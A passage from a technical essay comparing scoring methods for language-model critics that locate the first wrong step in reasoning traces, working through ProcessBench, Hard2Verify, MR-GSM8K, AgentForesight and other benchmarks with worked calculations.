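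Von Recum and colleagues publish one accuracy per task, without separating flawed from mistake-free traces. The counts in the dataset still limit the possible values of A_err and A_cor. In logical deduction, o3 answered 248 of 300 traces correctly. At most six of those can be mistake-free, so it located between 82% and 84% of the mistakes, and the pooled figure is close to A_err. In arithmetic, it answered 273 of 300 correctly, and 62 of the traces are mistake-free. Its A_err must be at least 89%, but its A_cor could be anywhere from 56% to 100%. It could therefore have scored 91% overall while raising false alarms on 27 of the 62 mistake-free traces.

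o3's gain over GPT-4 is far too large for a change in bias on mistake-free traces to explain. On arithmetic, o3 located at least 211 of the 238 mistakes, whereas GPT-4 located 99 with the whole-trace prompt. The lack of separate scores for traces with and without mistakes matters more when comparing strong models, because a point or two can decide their order.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, report accuracy on flawed and mistake-free traces separately for BIG-Bench Mistake. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, located 52% of the mistakes. They then pushed the model toward criticism by adding a vector to its internal activations, which raised the figure to 56% with a small loss of accuracy on mistake-free traces. Because the dataset has 1,708 flawed traces and only 478 mistake-free ones, pooled accuracy would have risen even if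 accuracy on the mistake-free traces had fallen by as much as 14 points. Only the separate figures rule out such a large increase in false alarms.

### Two opposite critics on ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues publish both accuracies and the number of solutions in each group, so anyone can calculate the pooled accuracy they chose not to report. Two small models are useful to compare because Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passes almost every solution, while Llama-3.1-8B flags almost every one. Both results come from a vote over eight answers.

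| Subset | Flawed share | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: A_err / A_cor (%) | Pooled (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: A_err / A_cor (%) | Pooled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.52 | 7.7 / 100.0 | 52.3 | 44.4 / 6.2 | 26.0 |
| MATH | 0.59 | 3.4 / 98.3 | 41.9 | 41.9 / 2.7 | 26.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.66 | 2.1 / 99.1 | 35.0 | 32.4 / 1.5 | 21.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.76 | 0.9 / 98.3 | 24.4 | 32.0 / 0.8 | 24.5 |

Neither the under-flagging Qwen model nor the over-flagging Llama model is a useful critic on GSM8K or Omni-MATH. The Qwen model located 16 of 207 errors in GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic and 7 of 759 in Omni-MATH's Olympiad problems. A flag from the Llama model is almost uninformative because it flags correct solutions too. Pooled exact-step accuracy hides these failures. It makes the Qwen model seem twice as good as the Llama model on GSM8K, and the two tie on Omni-MATH, at 244 and 245 exact answers out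 of 1,000. By harmonic mean, both score below 15 on GSM8K and below 2 on Omni-MATH.

The Qwen model's pooled accuracy falls by 28 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, mostly because a larger share of Omni-MATH's solutions are flawed. If that share were the same as in GSM8K, the model's accuracies on flawed and correct Omni-MATH solutions would combine to about 48%, only four points below its GSM8K result. The Llama model got worse at finding errors, but its pooled accuracy dropped by less than two points because Omni-MATH has a larger share of flawed solutions, where flagging an error can be correct. With GSM8K's share, its pooled accuracy would have dropped by nine points.

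Pooled accuracy can also rank a critic that rarely reports errors above one that finds many more of them. On MATH, the coding model located 20 of the 594 errors, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, located 183. Qwen2.5-7B also raised false alarms on more than half of the correct solutions, and its pooled accuracy was 36.6%, five points below the coding model's. Someone for whom false alarms are very harmful might prefer the coding model, but would do about as well with no critic.

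### Noticing an error and locating it

Reporting A_err and A_cor separately keeps the mix of flawed and correct solutions from affecting the scores, but A_err still gives no credit when a critic detects an error but names the wrong step. For a person who rereads every flagged solution, a flag one step late is far more useful than no flag. On average, the eight physics critics named a step that was too early in 14.7% of flawed solutions and too late in 20.9%. Exact match counts both groups as failures, along with the 38.3% that the critics judged correct.

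Tyen and colleagues tested the weaker ability by treating any reported mistake as a prediction that the trace's final answer was wrong. On logical deduction with the whole-trace prompt, GPT-4-Turbo had an exact-match accuracy of 21.33%. Its predictions about final answers scored 86.46 on F1, averaged over right and wrong answers in proportion to their numbers. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 78. The model clearly had some ability to tell which traces had failed, and its exact-match score gives little sign of this. The two scales are not comparable, however, and a trace can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer.

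### Accuracy over all steps

Another way to score a critic is to count the steps it labels correctly, which produces higher numbers. Fan and colleagues report both kinds of accuracy on AgentProcessBench (March 2026), which contains 1,000 runs by tool-using agents and 8,509 labelled steps. The critic labels each step as correct, neutral or wrong. Step accuracy is the share of all steps, pooled across runs, for which the critic's label matches the annotators'. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the critic and the annotators mark the same step as the first wrong one, or in which neither marks any step wrong.

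The best critic, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview with extended thinking, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake causes many later ones, and that recognizing the later steps as wrong is easier than tracing the cause. Their labelling rule would give critics credit for recognizing those later steps, since steps that depend on a mistake also count as wrong. On Ana's shopping sum, a critic that notices the problem only at step 2 would label three of the four steps correctly and still miss the first error.

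Correct steps also inflate the per-step figure, because a single false alarm counts as one wrong step under that measure but makes the whole solution wrong under exact match. The published step counts and proportions imply that roughly three in five steps in AgentProcessBench are correct, rising to about 77% on BFCL, its subset of function-calling tasks. A critic could therefore score about 77% on BFCL by labelling every step as correct. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview without extended thinking scored 77.6% on those steps and found the right first error, or rightly found none, in 40.8% of runs. With extended thinking, its step score rose about four points to 81.8%, while its exact-match score rose about 23 points to 64.0%.

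The share of correct steps depends on which agents produced the runs, much as e does. The weakest of the five agents, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes. Longer runs also count for more because they contribute more steps. Overall step accuracy therefore gives extra weight to τ²-Bench, a subset of long customer-service conversations that supplies a quarter of the runs but about two fifths of the steps.

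The two measures still rank the 20 critics similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but they can order a particular pair differently. Without extended thinking, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview scores higher than GPT-5.2-Chat on steps (78.3% to 74.8%) but lower on first errors (55.0% to 61.1%). First-error accuracy can also be higher than step accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of question-answering tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.6% on steps and 53.6% on first errors. This may be because calling a correct step neutral lowers a critic's step accuracy but cannot change which step it marks as the first error.

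First-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench is itself a pooled figure, because its denominator includes runs with and without errors. Fan and colleagues found that the strongest closed critic and the strongest open one both label too many steps correct, which would tend to raise their accuracy on error-free runs and lower it on the rest. The 65.8% combines these two effects, weighted by the benchmark's share of each kind of run.

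## The harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions

Reporting A_err and A_cor separately removes the effect of the mix, but two figures cannot rank critics when one critic is better on flawed solutions and another on correct ones. Zheng and colleagues combine the two accuracies into one number, their harmonic mean:

H = 2 × A_err × A_cor / (A_err + A_cor)

For the first critic in the invented set, H = 2 × 0.45 × 0.80 / 1.25 ≈ 0.58. The over-flagging critic scores 0.17 and the under-flagging critic 0.33, so the first critic has the highest harmonic mean.

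Zheng and colleagues rely mainly on this score because it balances being too critical against missing errors. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same reason in *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark of science and logic problems. This is a good reason to use both accuracies, but it would also support other averages, such as balanced accuracy.

### Limits on the score

If either accuracy is zero, so is the score. With greedy decoding on GSM8K, Qwen2-7B located 58 of the 207 errors but passed none of the 193 correct solutions, so it scored 0. Passing one correct solution would have raised its score to 1.0 out of 100. If both accuracies are zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and Kim and colleagues set the score to zero. They leave it undefined when a test set has no flawed solutions or no correct ones.

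The score can never be more than twice the smaller accuracy. To see why, write it as

H = 2 × A_err × [A_cor / (A_err + A_cor)]

The fraction in brackets is at most 1, so H is at most 2 × A_err. By symmetry, H is also at most 2 × A_cor. Because neither accuracy can exceed 1, H has a tighter limit of 2s/(1 + s), where s is the smaller accuracy.

This limit explains the scores of the two extreme critics on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B located only 7.7% of errors, so it could score at most 14.3, and it reached that score because it accepted every correct solution. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 6.2% of correct solutions, so it could score at most 11.7, and it scored 10.9.

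The limit also means that a critic with a published score of H must have both accuracies at or above H/(2 − H). A critic that scores 0.80 therefore locates the first error in at least two-thirds of flawed solutions and passes at least two-thirds of correct ones.

### Two different scores called F1

ProcessBench calls the harmonic-mean score F1, but F1 ordinarily means the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For this task, precision would be the share of all flags that mark the right step, and recall would be A_err. The first critic raised 53 flags, and 27 marked the right step, so its precision is 27/53 ≈ 0.51, its recall is 0.45 and its ordinary F1 is 0.48.

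Precision depends on the share of flawed solutions, because a test set with more correct solutions gives the critic more chances to raise false alarms. The harmonic-mean score does not depend on this share if the two accuracies stay fixed, since each is calculated only on its own group of solutions. The table compares the two scores for the invented critics, keeping all their rates fixed.

| Score | Share of flawed solutions | First critic | Over-flagging critic | Under-flagging critic |
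|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F1 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary F1 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Harmonic-mean score | any | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

When 95% of solutions are flawed, ordinary F1 gives the over-flagging critic and the first critic almost the same score, because there are few correct solutions to flag by mistake. The harmonic-mean score still reflects that the over-flagging critic wrongly flags nine in ten correct solutions.

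*Hard2Verify* uses the name Balanced F1 to avoid this confusion. It treats a correct solution as the positive case, so recall is A_cor. The score replaces precision with the true negative rate, which is A_err.

PRMBench, a benchmark in which a language model planted errors in correct solutions, also reports a score based on F1. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) describes this score as the plain average of two F1 scores, one for solutions with errors and one for fully correct solutions. The process reward model in *GPRM* scores 74.6 on PRMBench and 75.8 on ProcessBench, but these scores aren't comparable because the two benchmarks use different formulas and different solutions.

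The mix of flawed and correct solutions does not shift the harmonic-mean score, but it affects how precisely a test set can measure it. In Kim and colleagues' group with four correct solutions, each one changes A_cor by 25 percentage points. If A_err is 0.30, a critic that passes two of the four instead of three scores 0.38 instead of 0.43.

### What one more point of each accuracy is worth

The score does not weight the two accuracies equally unless they are equal. Differentiating H with respect to A_err, with A_cor held fixed, gives

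∂H/∂A_err = [2A_cor(A_err + A_cor) − 2A_err × A_cor] / (A_err + A_cor)² = 2A_cor² / (A_err + A_cor)²

By symmetry, the slope in A_cor is 2A_err² / (A_err + A_cor)². Dividing the first slope by the second gives the exchange rate between them:

points of A_cor that one point of A_err is worth = (A_cor / A_err)²

Llama-3.3-70B, a general model prompted as a critic, has an A_err of 31.0% and an A_cor of 94.1% on OlympiadBench. At these values, the harmonic mean rises by about 1.13 points for each added point of A_err, roughly nine times the 0.12 points for each added point of A_cor. The critic can therefore raise its score by flagging more solutions, even if it loses several points of A_cor for each point of A_err it gains.

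The rate is lower when measured in solutions because the subset has 661 flawed solutions and only 339 correct ones, so one correct solution changes the accuracy on its group more than one flawed solution does. One more exact hit makes up for about 4.7 more false alarms, while under pooled accuracy it would make up for exactly one.

This changes when a flag is worth the risk. Suppose that Llama-3.3-70B doubts one of these solutions, and that if the solution is flawed, it has a 50% chance of naming the right step. Let p be the probability that the solution is flawed. Compared with answering −1, a flag raises the expected score if

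4.7 × 0.5 × p > 1 − p

which holds when p is above about 0.30. The critic gains on average from flagging a solution that is more likely to be correct than flawed. Under pooled accuracy, p would have to be above 0.67.

The incentive reverses for critics that flag too much. On GSM8K, one point of A_cor raises Llama-3.1-8B's score about 51 times as much as one point of A_err, so its score would rise most if it passed more correct solutions. In both cases, the score rewards improving the lower accuracy. This is usually A_err, so the score rewards most critics for flagging more.

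### Two different critics with the same score

Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, has the same OlympiadBench score as Llama-3.3-70B, 46.7. The counts below follow from the published accuracies.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| A_err (%) | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| A_cor (%) | 94.1 | 69.9 |
| Exact hits, of 661 | 205 | 232 |
| False alarms, of 339 | 20 | 102 |
| Harmonic-mean score | 46.7 | 46.7 |

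Llama-3.1-70B located 27 more errors but raised five times as many false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious a false alarm is, which the score cannot take into account. Llama-3.1-70B lost about six points of A_cor for each point of A_err it gained. This is less than the rate of nine calculated above because the exchange rate changes with the accuracies. At Llama-3.1-70B's accuracies, it is only about four.

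Critics with this same score can differ even more. A critic that never raised a false alarm would score 46.7 by locating only 30.5% of errors. A critic that located 46.7% of errors would get the same score even if it raised false alarms on more than half of the correct solutions.

Such near-ties also occur in the published averages, which can make different critics look similar. GPT-4o averages 61.9 over the four subsets, and Qwen2.5-72B, with a vote over eight answers, averages 61.2. But across the whole benchmark, GPT-4o located 1,114 errors and raised 336 false alarms, while Qwen2.5-72B located 939 errors and raised 81 false alarms.

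High scores are less ambiguous. A critic that scores 46.7 could have an A_cor anywhere from 30.5% to 100%, but one that scores 90 must have an A_cor of at least 82%.

### Averaging over subsets

ProcessBench's overall score is the plain mean of four scores, one for each subset. This differs from averaging the accuracies and then taking their harmonic mean. Kim and colleagues pool the decisions from the parts of a divided dataset before calculating the score, because "averaging harmonic means gives a different statistic".

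Llama-3.3-70B scores 82.9, 59.4, 46.7 and 43.0 on the four subsets, for a mean of 58.0. Its A_err averages 43.75% over the subsets and its A_cor averages 94.03%, and the harmonic mean of these two averages is 59.7. When all 3,400 solutions are pooled, the model located 826 of the 2,221 errors and passed 1,108 of the 1,179 correct solutions, which gives a score of 53.3.

The choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares this model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human step labels.

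| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the four subset scores | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| Score from the mean accuracies | 59.7 | 56.9 |
| Score over all solutions as one set | 53.3 | 53.9 |

The process reward model scores higher on MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Llama-3.3-70B has the higher average only because it leads by almost 15 points on GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic. GSM8K contains 12% of the benchmark's solutions but counts for a quarter of the average, so the third method gives that lead much less weight.

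Averaging each accuracy across subsets before taking the harmonic mean never gives a lower result than averaging the subsets' scores, because the harmonic mean is a concave function of the two accuracies. The results are equal when the ratio of A_err to A_cor is the same on every subset, and they differ most when a critic's bias changes direction between subsets. Suppose a critic has an A_err of 0.9 and an A_cor of 0.1 on one subset, and the reverse on another. It scores 0.18 on each, but averaging the accuracies first would give it 0.50. That would rank this heavily biased critic above one with both accuracies at 0.4 on both subsets. ProcessBench averages the scores, which keeps opposite biases from cancelling out.

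### ProcessBench scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original results from December 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 87.9. Reasoning before answering seemed to help greatly, and o1-mini did well on both flawed and correct solutions. Even on Omni-MATH, its hardest subset, it located 74.8% of errors and passed 91.7% of correct solutions.

In May 2026, Sun and colleagues reported what appear to be the highest averages published that year. They ran eleven language models on ProcessBench and on their own benchmark, LSR-Ben, which uses the same score. LSR-Ben has 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, about half of them flawed. They tested seven of the models with extended reasoning both off and on, and the table shows five of those seven.

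| Critic | ProcessBench, off | ProcessBench, on | LSR-Ben, off | LSR-Ben, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 32.5 |

Recent process reward models score lower. The larger GPRM model, published in November 2026, averages 75.8 and the smaller one 74.3. Sun and colleagues list two older process reward models above both, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at 78.3 and Universal-PRM-7B at 77.8. o1-mini still ranks first in GPRM's own comparison table.

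o1-mini is unlikely to be better at mathematics than the leading models of 2026. Part of the 3.5-point difference between o1-mini and Gemini-3.8-flash may come from how each team ran its critics. Llama-3.3-70B averages 58.0 in Zheng and colleagues' main results, which use a vote over eight answers, and 55.1 with greedy decoding. Sun and colleagues, who averaged three separate runs, report 52.6 for the same model. These scores span 5.4 points, which is more than the difference between o1-mini and Gemini-3.8-flash.

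Newer critics may also apply a stricter standard than the annotators did. On LSR-Ben, with extended reasoning off, GPT-5.5 placed the first error before the labelled step in 41.7% of flawed solutions, compared with 24.3% for Gemini-3.8-flash. Some of those earlier steps could contain real faults that the annotators missed or chose to overlook. Sun and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for ProcessBench, so it is a guess that newer critics are stricter than the annotators there too.

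Label errors could also lower the scores of strong critics. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on Olympiad problems. The first three annotators agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, and 26.6% needed a fifth annotator. A perfect critic might therefore score well below 100, though nobody has measured by how much.

A benchmark can stop being useful for ranking the best models long before they reach 100. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation by whether the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically. A ProcessBench average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, according to a rough calculation that treats the solutions as independent and assumes accuracies like o1-mini's. The difference between two critics then has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Gemini-3.8-flash's lead of 3.4 points over DeepSeek-v3.2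 is too large to be sampling noise alone, but DeepSeek-v3.2's lead of 0.9 points over GPT-5.5 could be.

ProcessBench can therefore still separate some leading models if the same team tests them in the same way, but strong and weak models score close together on it. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scores within 11 points of Gemini-3.8-flash. On LSR-Ben the gap is 32 points, and GPT-5.5 moves ahead of DeepSeek-v3.2. LSR-Ben covers different subjects, so its wider spread may partly reflect differences in knowledge of science or skill at logic puzzles.

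Hard2Verify is also limited to mathematics, but uses harder problems and solutions by stronger models. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama-3.3-70B falls from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama-3.3-70B's published figures imply that it accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions but located only two of the 158 first errors. Its moderate ProcessBench average was a poor indication of how rarely it would find errors in stronger models' solutions.

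## Other ways to combine the two accuracies

Llama-3.3-70B scores only 2.50 on *Hard2Verify* because the score is the harmonic mean of its two accuracies. Their plain average is 49.44, which would make the model look like a reasonable critic even though it located almost no errors. Other benchmarks use weighted sums, correlations or versions of F1, and some of these formulas favour critics with the opposite bias, which report errors too readily.

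### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two accuracies:

B = (A_err + A_cor) / 2

The arithmetic mean of the two accuracies equals the pooled accuracy a critic would have if exactly half the solutions were flawed, so it does not depend on the benchmark's actual mix of flawed and correct solutions. Raising either accuracy by one point always raises the arithmetic mean by half a point, whereas the harmonic mean rises more if the point is added to the lower accuracy.

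In the invented set, the first critic scores 0.625, the under-flagging critic 0.575 and the over-flagging critic 0.300. The under-flagging critic located only 12 errors, compared with 27 for the first critic, but its A_cor of 0.95 makes up most of the difference.

Balanced accuracy tolerates under-flagging because a flag is a risky bet, which pays only if the solution is flawed and the critic names the right step. Suppose a critic doubts one of Hard2Verify's solutions and, if the solution is flawed, has an even chance of naming the right step. An exact hit raises A_err by 1/158 and a false alarm lowers A_cor by 1/42. If p is the probability that the solution is flawed, flagging raises the expected score only if

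0.5 × p/158 > (1 − p)/42

which requires p to be above about 0.88. Only 79% of the benchmark's solutions are flawed, so a critic with these odds that cannot tell flawed solutions from correct ones should never flag anything.

### Hard2Verify under both averages

For Hard2Verify, Salesforce researchers took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the Putnam and the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, and the researchers kept 200 solutions after removing unsuitable ones. Of these, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, so a critic cannot simply compare a final answer with one it has memorized.

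The team employed 52 annotators, who took 90 minutes on average to grade a solution and another 63 to review it. They labelled 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong. Only 42 solutions had no wrong step, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four of those in 72 attempts. If a proof left out a whole case, no particular step contained the mistake, so the annotators marked the last step wrong. A critic that detects such a gap but marks an earlier step wrong gets no credit.

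The team tested 23 prompted language models and six process reward models as critics. The table gives results for seven of the prompted models, all from 2024 or 2025, when they were asked for the index of the first wrong step.

| Critic | A_err (%) | A_cor (%) | Balanced accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.66 | 78.57 | 70.61 | 69.72 |
| o4-mini | 41.77 | 92.86 | 67.31 | 57.62 |
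| gpt-oss-120B | 49.37 | 78.57 | 63.97 | 60.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.95 | 80.95 | 53.45 | 39.30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.03 | 92.86 | 52.44 | 21.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.27 | 97.62 | 49.44 | 2.50 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 39.87 | 52.38 | 46.13 | 45.28 |

GPT-5 ranks first by both balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean, but the two averages rank the critics below it differently. Balanced accuracy puts Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B within about four points of one another, although they located 41, 19 and 2 errors respectively. It also ranks gpt-oss-20B, which located 63, below all three. The harmonic mean ranks gpt-oss-20B above those three and separates them by up to 37 points.

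Weak critics bunch together near 50 on balanced accuracy because they tend to accept most steps, right or wrong. Hard2Verify found that as performance worsens across the prompted critics, accuracy on wrong steps drops toward zero while accuracy on correct steps rises toward 100%. The average of the two therefore stays near 50 however few errors a critic finds. In one example from the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a polynomial identity after showing that the two sides were equal at a single point, and the critic Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without comment.

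It is unclear whether the harmonic mean compares GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-20B more fairly than balanced accuracy does. gpt-oss-20B located 44 more errors than GPT-4.1, but it raised 20 false alarms on the 42 correct solutions, while GPT-4.1 raised three. At GPT-4.1's accuracies, a one-point gain in A_err raises the harmonic mean about 60 times as much as a one-point gain in A_cor, and few users would weight the two that way. Balanced accuracy gives A_err too little weight, since it ranks a critic that finds 1% of first errors above one that finds 40%.

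Hard2Verify reports both averages, which together contain more information than either alone. Subtracting the harmonic mean H from B gives

B − H = (A_cor − A_err)² / (4B)

so the two accuracies are B + √(B(B − H)) and B − √(B(B − H)). For Llama-3.3-70B, the square root is √(49.44 × 46.94) ≈ 48.2, which gives accuracies of about 98% and 1%. The formula does not show which is which, but A_cor is the higher one for every critic on this benchmark except Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose two accuracies are almost equal. The paper's appendix confirms the result, with an A_cor of 97.62% and an A_err of 1.27%.

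Neither average distinguishes noticing an error from locating it. Hard2Verify therefore also uses the critics' step verdicts to check whether they recognize that a solution is flawed. When giving a verdict on every step, GPT-5 flagged 148 of the 158 flawed solutions and located the first error in 107. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 143 but located the first error in only 81. The two critics' harmonic means differ by four points if any flag on a flawed solution counts, and by 13 points if the critic has to locate the first error.

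The six process reward models are harder to compare with the prompted critics. Hard2Verify chose their thresholds on 100 of the 200 solutions, and the published percentages for four of the models fit scores calculated on the other 100, of which only 18 were correct. Using separate solutions for scoring avoids testing a threshold on the data used to choose it, but makes each correct solution worth 5.6 points of A_cor. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's A_cor of 55.56% would mean that it passed 10 of the 18.

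### MR-Score and the Matthews correlation

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, asked critics for three things: a verdict on the whole solution, the first wrong step, and an explanation of the error. Their benchmark has 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems, of which 1,571 are flawed. Some of the problems ask for a program, and others give the answer and ask for a missing number. MR-Score combines the three tasks:

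MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × A_err + w₃ × explanation accuracy

Explanation accuracy is the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names the right step and explains the error correctly. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how closely the critic's verdicts match the labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for verdicts unrelated to the labels and −1 if every verdict is wrong. MR-Score counts negative MCC values as zero.

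To calculate the correlation, let P be the number of correct solutions that the critic passes, D the number of flawed solutions that it flags at any step, M the number of missed errors and F the number of false alarms. Then

MCC = (P × D − M × F) / √[(P + M)(P + F)(D + M)(D + F)]

For the first invented critic, P is 32, D is 45, M is 15 and F is 8, so the correlation is (1,440 − 120)/2,445 ≈ 0.54. The correlation is 0.26 for the under-flagging critic and 0.10 for the over-flagging critic. A critic that flags far too much or far too little usually has a low correlation, because its verdicts hardly depend on the solution.

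Zeng and colleagues chose the correlation over F1 and balanced accuracy because they had noticed that many models accept or reject solutions almost blindly, and they wanted such models to score near zero. The correlation gives these models a near-zero score on the verdict, but it is only one of the three terms in their score. The table shows five of their critics, tested without worked examples. The harmonic means are calculated from A_err and A_cor.

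| Critic | A_cor (%) | A_err (%) | Explanation accuracy (%) | MCC × 100 | MR-Score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 63.3 | 50.5 | 57.3 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 11.3 | 32.9 | 18.0 | 20.4 | 22.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 31.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.2 | 29.1 | 15.0 | 5.1 | 17.2 | 5.8 |
| Deepseek-Math-7B-RL | 77.3 | 9.8 | 5.1 | 30.4 | 11.6 | 17.4 |

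Llama3-8B rejects almost every correct solution, yet its MR-Score is well above that of Deepseek-Math-7B-RL, which accepts more than three-quarters of them. The harmonic mean reverses this ranking. The paper does not give the weights, but 0.2 for the correlation, 0.3 for A_err and 0.5 for explanation accuracy reproduce the scores in the table. With these weights, the correlation contributes only 1.0 of Llama3-8B's 17.2 points. The other 16.2 depend only on flawed solutions, where extra flags cannot lower the score. A critic could score 80 out of 100 by flagging every solution, as long as it located and explained every real error.

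Adding three worked examples to the prompt changed Llama3-8B's bias. The share of correct solutions it passed rose from 3.2% to 40.9%, while A_err fell from 29.1% to 23.3%. Its MR-Score rose only from 17.2 to 17.4, because the gain in correlation barely outweighed the losses on the other two terms. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies rose from 5.8 to 29.7.

The choice of score also affects one of the paper's conclusions. Zeng and colleagues describe Phi3-3.8B as comparable to Qwen1.5-72B, a model about twenty times its size, and take this as evidence that size matters less than many people believe. But Phi3-3.8B rejects 89% of correct solutions, and its harmonic mean is little more than half that of the larger model.

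Zeng and colleagues say that they set the weights empirically to spread the models' scores apart, taking into account each task's difficulty and how closely automatic grading of the explanations matched human grading. These are reasons to give the harder tasks more weight, but they don't determine how heavily to penalize a false alarm. A formula can spread models apart partly by rewarding a bias that some of them have. Zeng and colleagues use plain accuracy for locating errors because a biased critic would struggle to score highly on a question with many possible answers. But among weak critics, a tendency to flag everything can still affect who ranks higher.

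The harmonic mean doesn't show whether a critic that found the right step also explained the error correctly, but explanation accuracy does. GPT-4-Turbo gave a correct explanation for about 95% of its exact hits, against 52% for Llama3-8B. However, grading explanations is error-prone. When GPT-4-Turbo graded explanations that accompanied the right step, it agreed with the experts 82% of the time, and its grades tended to be too lenient.

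### Exact-step F1 in AgentForesight

*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests critics on runs by teams of AI agents. After each step, the critic receives the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm and names a step. The label is the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction could have turned a failed run into a successful one. The test set has 163 failed runs and 169 sound ones.

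The paper's main score is an F1 for exact steps. Its appendix defines recall as the share of failed runs in which the critic names the labelled step, which corresponds to A_err. Precision is the share of exact hits among failed runs that triggered an alarm, which corresponds to the hit rate. Since A_err is the detection rate times the hit rate, the harmonic mean of precision and recall simplifies to

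F1 = 2 × A_err / (1 + detection rate)

Sound runs do not appear in this formula, so false alarms on them do not affect the score. On the invented set, the first critic raised 8 false alarms and the over-flagging critic raised 36, yet both score 0.51. The under-flagging critic scores 0.32. The definition would suit a benchmark such as Who&When, which contains only failed runs, but when a critic monitors a live run, no one yet knows whether the run will fail.

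The scores in the paper do not follow this definition. The detection rate cannot exceed 1, so F1 should never be lower than A_err. Yet the published F1 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 46.56 and its A_err is 53.99%. Most of the published scores instead fit a precision that divides by all alarms, including those on sound runs. The error counts for AgentForesight-7B, the critic that Zhang and colleagues trained, allow an exact check. It made 97 exact hits, misplaced 28 alarms on failed runs and raised four false alarms, so

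F1 = 2 × 97 / (163 + 97 + 28 + 4) = 0.6644

This matches the published 66.44, whereas the appendix's definition would give 67.36. The published score is therefore probably the ordinary F1 described earlier, which does penalize false alarms.

For the other two critics in the table, the scores under the appendix's definition use alarm counts inferred from the published F1.

| Critic | A_err (%) | False alarm rate (%) | F1 as defined | F1 as published | Harmonic mean of A_err and A_cor |
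|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 59.5 | 2.4 | 67.4 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 43.2 | 57.7 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.0 | 85.8 | 40.4 | 27.4 | 20.7 |

Leaving out false alarms would cut AgentForesight-7B's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro from about 20 points to 10. It would also make GPT-4.1 look moderately useful, even though that model interrupts 86% of error-free runs.

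Zhang and colleagues report the false alarm rate separately. It is the share of sound runs on which the critic raises any alarm, or 1 − A_cor. They plot it against A_err and mark a region they consider usable in practice, with a false alarm rate of at most 20% and an A_err of at least 50%. Of the ten critics they plot, only AgentForesight-7B falls inside it. That critic was trained on runs collected and labelled in the same way as the test runs, so its lead may be smaller on other runs. Separate limits prevent a good value on one rate from hiding a poor value on the other, but they cannot rank two critics that both pass or both fail.

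### Mixtures of F1 over steps

PRMBench and MPBench start from the verdict on each step. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, calculate one F1 with correct steps as the positive class and another with wrong steps as the positive class, then add them with weights:

PRM-Score = w₁ × F1(wrong steps) + w₂ × F1(correct steps)

Both parts pool steps across solutions, rather than averaging over flawed and correct solutions as Pisano and Navigli describe. The second part is meant to offset models' biases. Song and colleagues, like Zeng and colleagues, chose weights that would spread out the models' scores. *MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula with both weights at 0.5 for problems that combine text and images.

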